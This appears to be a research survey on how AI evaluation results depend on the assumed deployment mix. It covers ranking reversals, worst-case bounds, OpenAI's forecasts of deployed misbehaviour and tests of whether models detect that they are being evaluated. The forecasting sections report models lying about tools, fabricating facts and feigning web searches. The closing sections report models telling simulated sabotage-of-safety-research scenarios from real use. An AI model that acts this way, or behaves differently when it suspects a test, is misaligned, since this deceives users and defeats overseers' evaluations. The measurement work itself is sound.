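When the candidates disagree about the order, linearity shows exactly where it changes. Let s be developer use's share of combined consumer and developer traffic. A's failure rate is 0.185 points lower than B's in consumer chat and 0.49 points higher in developer use. On the combined traffic, the difference between A and B is

−0.185(1 − s) + 0.49s

which is zero when s = 0.185 / (0.185 + 0.49) = 0.274. A is safer until developer use passes about 27% of the combined traffic. This is the *tipping share*, the share of one context in the total traffic at which a conclusion reverses.

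For combined consumer and workplace traffic, the same calculation gives a break-even workplace share of 0.185 / (0.185 + 0.055), or about 77%. With all three contexts, A is safer when 0.185 times the consumer share exceeds 0.49 times the developer share plus 0.055 times the workplace share.

The tipping share makes forecasting easier because a company only has to predict whether the actual share will fall above or below it. A company that expects developers to account for between 5% and 15% of traffic can choose A without settling on a figure. If its forecasts range from 15% to 40%, it needs a more precise forecast or another basis for choosing.

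*On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (Raitses, 2026) recommends recording which settings of an analysis preserve a decision and which change it. In its small demonstration, a computed route changed somewhere between two tested settings, but the exact point remained unknown. An evaluator comparing average failure rates needs only one division to calculate where the decision changes.

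### Four ways to summarise the candidates

Evaluators can condense the results into a single statement in several ways, each of which suits a different decision.

| Summary | Result in the example | What it assumes | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates agree | "Under 1.5%" survives; "A is safer" does not | Every candidate belongs in the set | Making a claim to customers in every context |
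| Range | A: 0.335% to 1.31%; B: 0.52% to 0.82% | The set includes the extremes that matter | Planning for uncertain traffic, such as how many reviewers to hire |
| Weighted average | With shares of 50% consumer, 30% developer and 20% workplace, A: 0.70%; B: 0.63% | Someone can justify the shares | Minimising total failures with one model for everyone |
| Worst case | A: 1.31%; B: 0.82% | The worst candidate is plausible | Avoiding a high failure rate in any context |

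The most demanding rule is to accept a claim only if it holds under every candidate distribution. When the distributions disagree, the company still has to choose a model, and the rule doesn't help it do so. The rule also ignores the size of a failure. Model A loses by 0.055 points in the workplace and by 0.49 in developer use, and either loss is enough to reject the claim that A is safer.

A range shows how much one model's result varies, but comparing two models' ranges can mislead. The ranges here overlap, and they could overlap just as much if B were safer in all three contexts. To compare the models, an evaluator should calculate the difference between their results under each candidate distribution and report the range of those differences, which here runs from −0.185 to +0.49 points.

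A weighted average is reliable only if the shares are. Changing the shares to 70% consumer, 10% developer and 20% workplace gives 0.50% for A and 0.57% for B, which reverses their order.

The main advantage of comparing worst cases is that it doesn't require traffic shares, which helps when nobody can forecast traffic. Here the comparison favours B. But a company with almost only consumer traffic that chose B for this reason would accept a higher failure rate for nearly all its users because of a context it hardly serves. It could instead compare how much each choice might raise its failure rate. B's failure rate is at most 0.185 points higher than A's, while A's can be up to 0.49 points higher than B's.

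The better model changes from one candidate distribution to another, so the company may do better by using both. If it can use different models in different products, it can give A to consumers and B to everyone else. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the overall failure rate would fall to 0.54%, lower than with either model alone.

### Testing distributions that nobody has listed

The worst case in the table is the worst of only three candidate distributions. An evaluator who doubts that list can search a much larger set for the worst one. *Bounded reweighting* starts from a reference distribution and includes every distribution in which no kind of case is more than c times as common as in the reference.

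With consumer chat as the reference and c equal to 2, coding can rise to 10% and advice to 30%, leaving 60% for everyday questions. A's failure rate under that mix is 0.47%, the highest of any permitted distribution. This limit is tighter than the simple cap of c times the original rate, 0.67%, because it uses the failure rate for each kind of request. With c equal to 5, coding reaches 25%, advice makes up the other 75%, and A's highest failure rate is 0.875%.

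The same search can test whether a ranking holds. The distribution least favourable to A's lead has as much coding as possible, and the rest is everyday questions, where A's advantage is smallest. A stays ahead as long as no kind of request becomes more than about 3.3 times as common as in consumer chat. In developer use, coding is twelve times as common, far above that limit.

The same calculation can be described as finding the *worst-case subpopulation*, the group of users or requests with the highest failure rate among all groups that make up at least a given share of current traffic. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that this is equivalent to limiting how far traffic might shift. For example, a minimum share of 20% corresponds to a limit of c = 5. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) point out in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* that the result is the average over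 the worst tail, which investors call conditional value-at-risk.

The minimum share needs a justification. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on the size of a group that people already care about. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the sample, so they could set the minimum at 5% to protect groups of that size. An evaluator can also set the highest acceptable failure rate and find the smallest share at which the worst group still meets it. For A in consumer chat and a limit of 1.5%, that share is 7.5%, made up of all the coding requests and a sixth of the requests for advice. This share is related to the tipping share, but it covers every group that the chosen categories can define.

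The choice of categories matters as much as the minimum share. If the evaluator could pick out individual responses, the worst 1% of A's consumer traffic would contain every failure and have a failure rate of 33.5%, but those responses would not correspond to any recognisable group of users. With only the three broad categories, the evaluator would miss a group such as Portuguese speakers asking about medicines. Li and colleagues therefore choose a set of attributes, train a model to predict the failure rate from them, and average the highest predictions, with a correction for the model's errors. Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed a similar correction earlier, but Li and colleagues dispute that it works and say they found errors in the proof.

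Subbaswamy and colleagues refine this approach by holding some features fixed. In a hospital, they might keep the patients the same and vary only how often doctors order a certain test. An AI company could similarly keep the mix of topics fixed and vary the languages within each topic. This excludes worst cases that combine changes nobody expects to happen together.

Bounded reweighting still requires a known failure rate for every kind of case. *Partial identification*, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski, does not. The analyst reports every value consistent with the data and the assumptions they are willing to defend, rather than assuming enough to get a single figure. Suppose 4% of workplace requests include a spreadsheet, and the company has never tested A on one. A fails on 0.695% of the rest. If A never failed on spreadsheet requests, its overall rate would be 0.67%,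 and if it always failed, 4.67%. Without further assumptions, the company can't say that the rate is below 1.5%. If it can defend an assumption that A fails on at most 10% of spreadsheet requests, the upper limit drops to 1.07%, which is below 1.5%. The overall rate would reach 1.5% only if A failed on about 21% of them.

The analysis by Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael applies similar reasoning to unrecorded differences between contexts. They show that the error in an adjusted estimate is at most

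ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The evaluator can calculate σ and ν from the data. σ measures how badly the recorded features predict failures, and ν² is the average squared weight, the same 7.38 that reduced the effective sample size above. Uneven weights therefore increase the possible bias as well as the sampling error. The other three numbers describe how strongly the unrecorded features affect failures, how strongly they affect the weights, and how closely those two effects are related. The evaluator has to assume values for these, perhaps by hiding a recorded feature and measuring how much it would have mattered. For A in developer use, σ × ν is about 15.7 percentage points. If the product of the other three numbers were only 0.02, the true rate could be 1.62%, which is above the threshold.

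Such bounds can be too cautious to be useful. In the multi-site experiments, Jin and colleagues found that worst-case intervals covered the true results but were too wide. They got shorter intervals that still covered the true results by assuming that unrecorded differences between sites were no larger than recorded ones when both were measured on a common scale. They limit this finding to settings like theirs, in which the sites were trying to be alike, whereas consumer chat and developer use differ by design.

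### Sampling error and disagreement between candidates

Two candidates can give different results because the model really fails more often under one of them, or because the evaluator happened to draw unusual cases. A confidence interval for each comparison helps to separate the two. Suppose the company grades 10,000 new conversations per model in each context and the measured rates match the tables above:

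| Context | A's rate minus B's (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | −0.185 | −0.366 to −0.004 |
| Developer use | +0.490 | +0.206 to +0.774 |
| Workplace use | +0.055 | −0.171 to +0.281 |

The intervals for consumer chat and developer use lie on opposite sides of zero, so the ranking depends on the context. The workplace interval includes zero, so the company should call that result undecided rather than count it as a win for B.

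The evidence would be much weaker if the company had only reweighted its 10,000 consumer conversations. The estimated difference in developer use would still be 0.49 points, but the interval would run from about −0.42 to +1.40, so the apparent reversal could be due to chance. Testing more candidate distributions would not help, because they would all reuse the same ten or so coding failures by A.

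The claim that A's failure rate is below 1.5% needs the same check. With 10,000 developer conversations, the upper 95% confidence limit for that rate is about 1.5%, so the data don't yet firmly support the claim. Doubling the sample lowers the limit to about 1.45%.

A tipping share has sampling error too. With 10,000 conversations per model in each context, the interval for the difference between A and B includes zero at every developer share from about 1% to 53%. The company can report 27% as its best estimate, but it shouldn't be confident that one model is better at 25% and the other at 30%.

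Running both models on the same prompts can narrow these intervals without increasing the number of prompts. If A and B tend to fail on the same hard requests, the shared difficulty cancels out when the evaluator compares the models prompt by prompt. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating the difference directly instead of subtracting two separate estimates.

To say that a conclusion survives, the evaluator must confirm it under every candidate distribution. Adding candidates only makes that harder, so an ordinary 95% standard for each one is enough. But someone who searches twenty candidates for a reversal will sometimes find one by chance, and should require stronger evidence for each.

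Some disagreements are too small to be worth resolving. If the true difference between the two models' workplace failure rates is 0.055 percentage points, the company would need roughly 170,000 conversations per model to determine which is safer there. Choosing the wrong model would lead to about one extra failure in every 1,800 responses.

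## How much model rankings and expressed values change with deployment context

In the invented example, models A and B swapped ranks between consumer chat and developer use because they failed on different kinds of request. Real models also have different weak points, and several research groups have measured how much this matters. Some changed only the mix or weighting of test items, while others tested models on the same items in different settings.

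### Changing the mix of questions

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, which merges 54 existing benchmarks and labels each question by subject, skill and whether it concerns a particular culture. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English and 21,500 Korean questions. They then drew test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, with a quota for each subject, and in the subject proportions of two evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. Humanities and social science questions make up more than half of MixEval but only 25.5% of Chatbot Arena.

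After 100 simulations, a typical model's accuracy varied across the four methods by 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. The largest changes were 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean. Comparing each model's ranks under every pair of methods gives 90 comparisons per language, and the ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of the English comparisons and 54.4% of the Korean ones. A significant difference here means only that the shift was detectable. All the simulated tests draw on one pool of answers, so running more simulations would make ever smaller shifts significant.

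The scores by subject show more about how far the mix can move a ranking. In English, 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science and "art and sports". Yet the mix hardly affects which model comes first or last. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest accuracy in four of the six subjects, and Qwen3-30B had the highest in the other two, science and technology. Every other model scored below Qwen3-Next-80B in all six, so one of these two would come first whatever share each subject received. OLMo-3-7B would always come last, because it had the lowest score in every subject.

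Which of the two Qwen models leads depends on the mix of subjects. Qwen3-Next is ahead by 2.5 points in humanities and social science, and Qwen3-30B by 9.6 points in technology. In a test made up of those two subjects, Qwen3-30B leads overall when technology makes up more than about 21% of the test.

The researchers also built five test sets for particular uses. Qwen3-Next led three of them, Qwen3-30B led the one for a legal chatbot, and Qwen3-32B led the one for a Korean counselling assistant. Qwen3-Next led the set on science and technology even though Qwen3-30B had the higher accuracy in both subjects. The topics within each subject may explain this, since Qwen3-30B was 10.8 points ahead on statistics but 1.2 points behind on mathematics. An evaluator who reweights by broad subjects could therefore still predict the wrong leader.

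### Five mixtures of tasks for routers

*Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* warns that the best router can depend on the mix of tasks, but its own four routers kept the same order in all five mixtures it tried. The tasks were 60 general questions, 30 function calls (requests that a program carry out an operation), 100 customer-service sessions and 100 tasks on websites. The success rates were:

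| Mixture | Aurelio | vLLM | LiteLLM and RouteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions only | 68.3% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Half general questions, a quarter function calls, a quarter customer service | 74.8% | 57.6% | 49.4% |
| Equal shares of all four | 63.2% | 51.3% | 44.7% |
| Mostly website tasks | 38.5% | 29.5% | 24.5% |
| Weighted towards cheap tasks | 69.6% | 44.4% | 36.4% |

The levels change a great deal, and Aurelio's best result is almost twice its worst. (The weights printed for the website-heavy mixture would give Aurelio 36.8% rather than 38.5%, but the order is the same either way.)

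These mixtures were unlikely to change the leader. LiteLLM and RouteLLM beat Aurelio only on function calls, by 83.3% to 81.1%, and trail it by 11 to 38 points on everything else. Function calls would have to exceed about 83% of all tasks for either to overtake Aurelio, and none of the mixtures contained more than 25%. The 2.2-point lead could also be due to chance, since there were only 30 function calls. Second place is less secure, because a mixture of 40% function calls and 60% website tasks would bring LiteLLM level with vLLM.

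The choice of competitors mattered more than the choice of mixture. Aurelio sent nearly every task to the same mid-priced model, while LiteLLM and RouteLLM sent everything to the cheapest one, so the study largely compared two models. Aurelio led the other three routers in all five mixtures, but it was not always the best available option. In the equal mixture, always using the most expensive model would succeed on 65.4% of tasks, compared with Aurelio's 63.2%.

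### Changing the weights in an overall score

The top-ranked model is easier to displace when thousands of models compete. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of benchmark weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes each set add up to 1, and counted how often another model replaced the equal-weight leader. The distribution's parameter α controls how far the weights vary from equality. The second column below gives the standard deviation of each weight around one sixth.

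| α | Typical change in a weight | Leader changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 percentage points | 12% of trials |
| 5 | 7 points | 19% |
| 1 | 14 points | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29 points | 63% |

Changing each weight by about seven points was enough to replace the top-ranked model in nearly one trial in five. Twenty-three models came first at least once when α was 1.

The ranking as a whole was much steadier. Sha and Zhao removed one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and compared the new ranking with the old one using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The value was 0.946, so about 97% of pairs kept their order. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth. A high rank correlation therefore gives little assurance about first place, which is often all a buyer cares about. Many models on the leaderboard were variants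 of one another, so the top scores were probably close.

Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, found a more stable order among seven models that each ran a simulated online clothing shop. The overall score is weighted 70% on growth in the shop's assets, 20% on reliable shipping and refunds, and 10% on attending to the shop throughout. They recalculated the score with weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, and again with asset growth alone. The top four models and the last one kept their places. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped fifth and sixth place when reliability counted for more.

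No choice of weights could have reordered the top four. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Claude Opus 4.8 on both assets and reliability, Opus beat Claude Fable 5 on both, Fable beat Qwen3.8-Max on both, and every model had full marks for attendance. Evaluators can check for this kind of dominance before trying alternative weights.

These weights express how much a shop owner values each result, whereas a deployment distribution describes how often each situation arises. StoreBench's 11 scenarios are closer to a deployment distribution. DeepSeek led in four, Opus in four, Fable in two and Qwen in one. All four of Opus's wins involved a shock: a failed supplier, a sudden fall in demand, a trade war, and several crises at once. If those four scenarios made up more than about 58% of a shop's work, rather than the benchmark's 36%, Opus would overtake DeepSeek. However, this grouping was chosen after seeing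 the results, and each scenario score averages only nine runs, so it would need to be tested on new runs.

Apparent sensitivity to context can also come from a scoring error. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, combined six quality scores for seven models using seven sets of weights, such as "Medical Triage" and "Legal/Compliance". An earlier version of the analysis showed large ranking reversals between the sets, but these disappeared after Şenol and colleagues corrected two scoring faults. One fault had credited a model with choosing option D because the letter appeared in a word such as "drastic". With correct scoring, six of the seven sets gave the same ranking. The seventh, for small devices, put half the weight on efficiency and swapped two pairs of models, whose overall scores under those weights differed by only 0.005 and 0.001.

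### The same choices in five contexts

All these recalculations reuse answers that the models had already given. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected new answers in each context to check earlier claims that a language model has a single stable set of preferences and values.

Each prompt asked a model to choose between two options. In four contexts, a line before the choice said that the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task before choosing. The fifth context, called neutral, included only the question. Trhlik and colleagues tested five models, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They presented every pair of options in both orders and repeated each choice 10 or 20 times, which produced over 1.2 million decisions.

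In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", and two had factual answers, such as which has the higher life expectancy. Comparing each model's choices on each question across ten pairs of contexts gave 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly between contexts in 37% of them, while chance alone would produce about 5%. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most often, in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B least often, in 15.

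Trhlik and colleagues ran two controls on Llama-3.3-70B to see whether any small change to a prompt would have the same effect. Changing the deployment context produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons for this model, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The shifts from deployment context were moderate. On matters of taste, the gap in average rank between the richer "Global North" countries and the "Global South" countries moved by an average of 1.9 places out of 15. On factual questions, it moved by 0.4.

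The other experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in different regions, gains and losses of money, and an AI system avoiding shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues estimated a score for each outcome from the choices, setting "no change" at zero. The broad order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Still, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Outcomes about animals moved by an average of 3.1 places, those about human life by 2.9, and world events, which include extreme cases such as nuclear war, by 1.4.

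Dividing one outcome's score by another's gives an exchange rate between them. If a death averted scores 2 and a sum of money scores 1, the model's choices imply that averting the death is worth twice as much as the money. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest exchange rate found in the five contexts by the smallest. Each model's median ratio ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude, with an average of 2.47 over the models. An exchange rate of 2 in one context could therefore be about 5 in another.

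That figure compares the two most extreme contexts for each pair of outcomes. The typical change between two contexts was 1.55-fold. Sampling noise alone would push both figures above 1, and a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is near zero. The finding that exchange rates vary is more certain than the exact factor by which they vary.

Some of the shifts concern choices that matter to AI safety. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and none in the other three contexts.

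The neutral prompt was the second most unusual of the five contexts, although earlier work used bare questions as if their results were typical of all contexts. Outcomes moved by an average of 2.7 places in comparisons involving the neutral prompt, compared with 3.0 for the Reddit post and about 2.3 for each of the other three contexts. In the country experiment, all five models ranked the Global North higher under the neutral prompt than in their own average across contexts, and ranked the Global South higher than that average in the vlog script. An evaluator who asks only bare questions would therefore overstate how much these models favour the North in other settings.

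### Why a new context needs new answers

Reweighting changes how much each kind of case counts, but not what a model does in each case. Trhlik and colleagues asked the same questions equally often in all five contexts, so every weight would be 1 and reweighting would leave the neutral answers unchanged. Treating "a question inside a Reddit post" as a separate kind of case does not help, because the neutral sample contains none of those and the overlap condition fails.

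The evaluator therefore has to run the model again in each context. The two experiments used about 50,000 decisions per model per context, and the number of contexts multiplies quickly when languages, tools and system instructions also vary. The evaluator also cannot measure the shift in one model and apply it to others, since Claude's choices changed in more than twice as many comparisons as Llama-3.1-8B's.

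With those answers, the evaluator can extend a conclusion about an average, such as how often a model chooses one outcome over another, from the five contexts to any mixture of them. Exchange rates are not averages, so the evaluator would have to estimate them again for each mixture.

StoreBench contains a similar case with agents. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also had the seven models run the shop for a simulated year, using different software to connect the models to their tools. DeepSeek stayed first, but Muse Spark 1.2 rose from last place to fifth and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from fifth to last. The rank correlation between the year-long and 30-day runs is 0.75. In four of its nine year-long runs, Gemini stated that a background process was running the shop and waited instead of acting. Its score averaged about 0.1 in those runs and 0.8 in the other five. Reweighting the 30-day scores could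 not have predicted this. Both the task length and the software changed, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

### Which conclusions survived

The researchers chose these mixtures and contexts rather than sampling them from real use, so the 19% in BenchScope is not the probability that a buyer's own needs would change the leader, and the 37% in the country experiment is not the share of real deployments in which a model's choices would differ. Trhlik and colleagues picked contexts that differ in formality, audience and point of view; five kinds of formal article might have given a much lower figure. Trhlik and colleagues expect wider coverage to reveal more instability. Adding contexts can only raise the share of outcomes that change rank somewhere, but it could raise or lower the share of differences between pairs of contexts that are significant.

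It is also unclear what changed inside the models. A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what its user wants to say, and Trhlik and colleagues do not distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences. The distinction matters little to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model will write in that context, but much more to someone who wants to know how it would act in an unfamiliar setting.

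Within these limits, whether a conclusion held across mixtures depended heavily on its type. Levels rarely stayed the same, as the router results show. Conclusions about whether a result passed a threshold held when the result was far enough from it. For example, Aurelio succeeded on more than 30% of tasks in all five mixtures, but on more than 60% in only four. Broad rankings mostly held, and so did the order of any two models when one was ahead on every component of the score. First place often changed among close rivals, and exchange rates between outcomes were among the least stable results.

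There is less evidence about direction, but one StoreBench experiment is relevant. Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on five other shop scenarios and then tested it on the original 11. Its average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373. It improved in ten scenarios and fell slightly, from 0.110 to 0.082, in the one where the model has to rebuild the shop. Training would lower the average only if that scenario made up more than about three quarters of the work.

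## How far misbehaviour forecasts and realism tests depend on the reference traffic

The researchers who varied mixtures and contexts could not check which version was closest to real use. OpenAI can check this because it sees what its models do after release. After forecasting misbehaviour from one sample of conversations, it can measure the actual rate and work out how much less accurate a forecast from a different sample would have been.

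### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

In OpenAI's simulation, the unreleased model writes the next reply in past conversations, and graders label the result. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent traffic, so people who send many messages count for more. They generate only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early trials. They search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list, then fix a grading prompt for each kind and calculate the forecast rates. After release, they use the same prompts on real conversations to check the forecasts.

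The main experiments used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The sample leaves out business accounts, the API, Codex, Temporary Chats, employees' conversations and conversations with attached files. OpenAI measured the outcomes on traffic with the same exclusions, so the accuracy figures measure how well one filtered sample predicts another and don't cover business customers.

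### How accurate the forecasts were

The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. Five of them appear below, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
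| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are very good and the last is off by a factor of 21. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This somewhat overstates how good the method is, because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremist content, and even a crude forecast would get much of that pattern right.

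The crudest forecast is that every rate will stay where it was with the previous model. The simulation beat this "previous-rate" baseline in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4 but did not beat it overall. The team had chosen its scoring rule in advance. If a forecast puts the rate at p and graders then find K cases in N replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. Averaging this over the categories gives common misbehaviours most of the influence. In units of 0.0001, the poor forecast for fabricated facts cost the simulation 9.96 relative to the baseline, and the good forecast for lying about tools gained it 9.74. The 20 categories together left it 6.46 behind. Without fabricated facts it would have finished 3.50 ahead, so the overall result depends heavily on one category, and the difference was well within what chance could produce.

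The baseline does best when rates change little. The simulation beat it in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of these larger changes. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change this much. Among changes of any size, the simulation got the direction right in 20 of 27 comparisons involving disallowed content, or 74%.

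### Replacing recent traffic with difficult prompts or WildChat

Williams and colleagues tried two other reference distributions. One was the set of difficult conversations from OpenAI's system cards, and comparing models on it gave the right direction in 16 of the same 27 cases.

Failure rates on difficult prompts are far too high to serve as forecasts, so the team used data from earlier models to convert them into estimated rates in deployment. This worked poorly for non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the difficult prompts, which gave an estimate of 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4. The simulation had predicted 12.0, and it was more accurate in six of the nine categories where the team could compare the two methods.

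The other alternative was WildChat. For each of three models, the team regenerated the last reply in 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and graded the results as before. It measured error by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller. On average, forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic and 2.44 with WildChat. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, a factor of 1.75 means a forecast of about 11 or 35, and a factor of 2.44 means about 8 or 49.

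A forecast that far off could still support a claim that a rate is below 200 per 100,000, but it would be little use for a limit of 25 per 100,000. The results were weaker for ranking models. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases. This is better than chance, but an outside auditor relying on them would pick the wrong model more than a third of the time.

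Outside auditors have another disadvantage, because companies seldom show them a model's private reasoning. OpenAI's graders read this reasoning when they look for deception and similar misconduct. When the team hid it from the graders, the average error for those categories on WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

The comparison also favours WildChat because its users were talking to older versions of ChatGPT, and the team used their conversations to predict the behaviour of newer versions. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat would predict the behaviour of another company's models equally well.

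### Errors from old conversations and errors from the simulation

A forecast can go wrong because people hold different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated setup differs from the real product. The team separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on those with GPT-5.2. In the notation introduced earlier, r(X → Y) is the rate for model X on conversations with model Y, and r(X) is the rate in actual use. Then

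r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first bracketed factor, only the conversations change. The second keeps the conversations the same and compares the simulation with the deployed product. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

The simulated setup caused most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect setup, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the setup must account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects that most errors of this kind arose because it generated replies with different software from the product's, a mismatch it has since corrected. A larger or newer sample of conversations would not have fixed these errors. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated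 search would have found it before that release, so the method could detect the behaviour and still badly misjudge how common it would become.

The first bracket also measures how much a failure rate changes when a model handles its own traffic instead of its predecessor's, which Perdomo and colleagues' theory left open. The rate changed by a factor of at most about 2.5 in 20 categories. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product, and other things, such as the season, may have changed between the two samples. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that forecasts would be as accurate if a new model could do something its predecessor could not.

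The choice of which weeks to sample can affect a forecast even when the model stays the same. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's period of use than between one model and the next. In the categories with the largest changes, the new model made more difference. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may have caused some of the variation within a period, so users may not account for all of it. The team had sampled from long periods, one of them three months, to cover seasonal changes, but later concluded that sampling the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts. An evaluator could treat traffic from a recent fortnight and from a full quarter as two candidate distributions and see whether the forecast changes.

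Coding agents' sessions are harder to imitate because a single one can involve hundreds of operations on files and services that the evaluator would have to recreate. The team used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex. A second model simulated the results of the agent's operations, and could be given the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then saw the start of a session with one real and one simulated ending, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. Misalignment rates were also similar in simulated and real sessions. These results are encouraging for internal coding work, but they don't include figures for outside customers.

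### What counts as deployment in tests of evaluation awareness

Tests of evaluation awareness also depend on a reference distribution, because somebody has to supply the examples of deployment.

OpenAI's reference traffic was ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, which its detector seldom mistook for tests. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's private reasoning for explicit remarks that it was being tested. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. On all three of the team's measures, the rate in simulated deployments was within 2.6 times the rate in real traffic.

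Part of the contrast with traditional tests may arise because several of them were coding tasks for agents, whereas the reference traffic excluded Codex. The detector often relied on exam-style questions or requests to produce a particular Python file, and such file requests might look ordinary next to real coding sessions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used coding sessions from the start. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised the tasks from the institute's own Claude Code sessions, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had models attempt them again in a simulated environment. This let them separate suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by an unusual task.

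When shown one simulated and one real session of ordinary tasks, most models did no better than chance at identifying the simulation, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Simulations made with the same software were much easier to identify when the scenario gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. The models often gave the reason that the situation was more sensitive and higher-stakes than the institute's everyday work.

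Souly and colleagues note that such suspicion would matter less if real deployment included the same tasks, since a model would then be equally suspicious in testing and in deployment. Whether the sabotage scenarios look artificial therefore depends partly on whose sessions represent deployment. Sessions from an AI company whose staff use the model for sensitive safety research would be a better reference for these scenarios than the institute's coding logs.

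A third group, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), assembled the reference for *EvalDetectBench* from many public sources. It contains 333 deployment transcripts, made up of 188 chats and 145 agent sessions. The largest source, with 115 transcripts, is DataClaw, a tool people use to publish their own coding-agent histories. Other sources include chats found on Reddit and conversations that volunteers shared.

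Some of the entries in the pool are debatable. It includes 20 conversations from an Anthropic collection in which people deliberately attacked a model. RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for provoking toxic text, is listed as both an evaluation and a deployment source. Li and colleagues say the pool is unlikely to match any company's actual traffic, and they built the benchmark so that others can replace the pool.

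### Whether the rates can be compared

The studies use different measures as well as different references:

| Study | Examples of deployment | The model's task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | ChatGPT conversations | Label one transcript | Flags 98.9–100% of traditional tests and 5.38% of real use |
| Souly and colleagues | The institute's Claude Code sessions | Pick the test from a pair | At most 62% correct on ordinary tasks |
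| Li and colleagues | Public chats and agent sessions | Answer up to five questions about one transcript | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | 20 WildChat conversations and 20 Claude Code sessions | Rank a pair by realism | The standard audit wins 10% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 2% for Opus 4.8 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real transcript, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Subtracting the AUROC from 1 gives a rough realism win rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.88 on EvalDetectBench, so real transcripts would look more test-like than tests about 12% of the time, which is close to the 10% in the last row.

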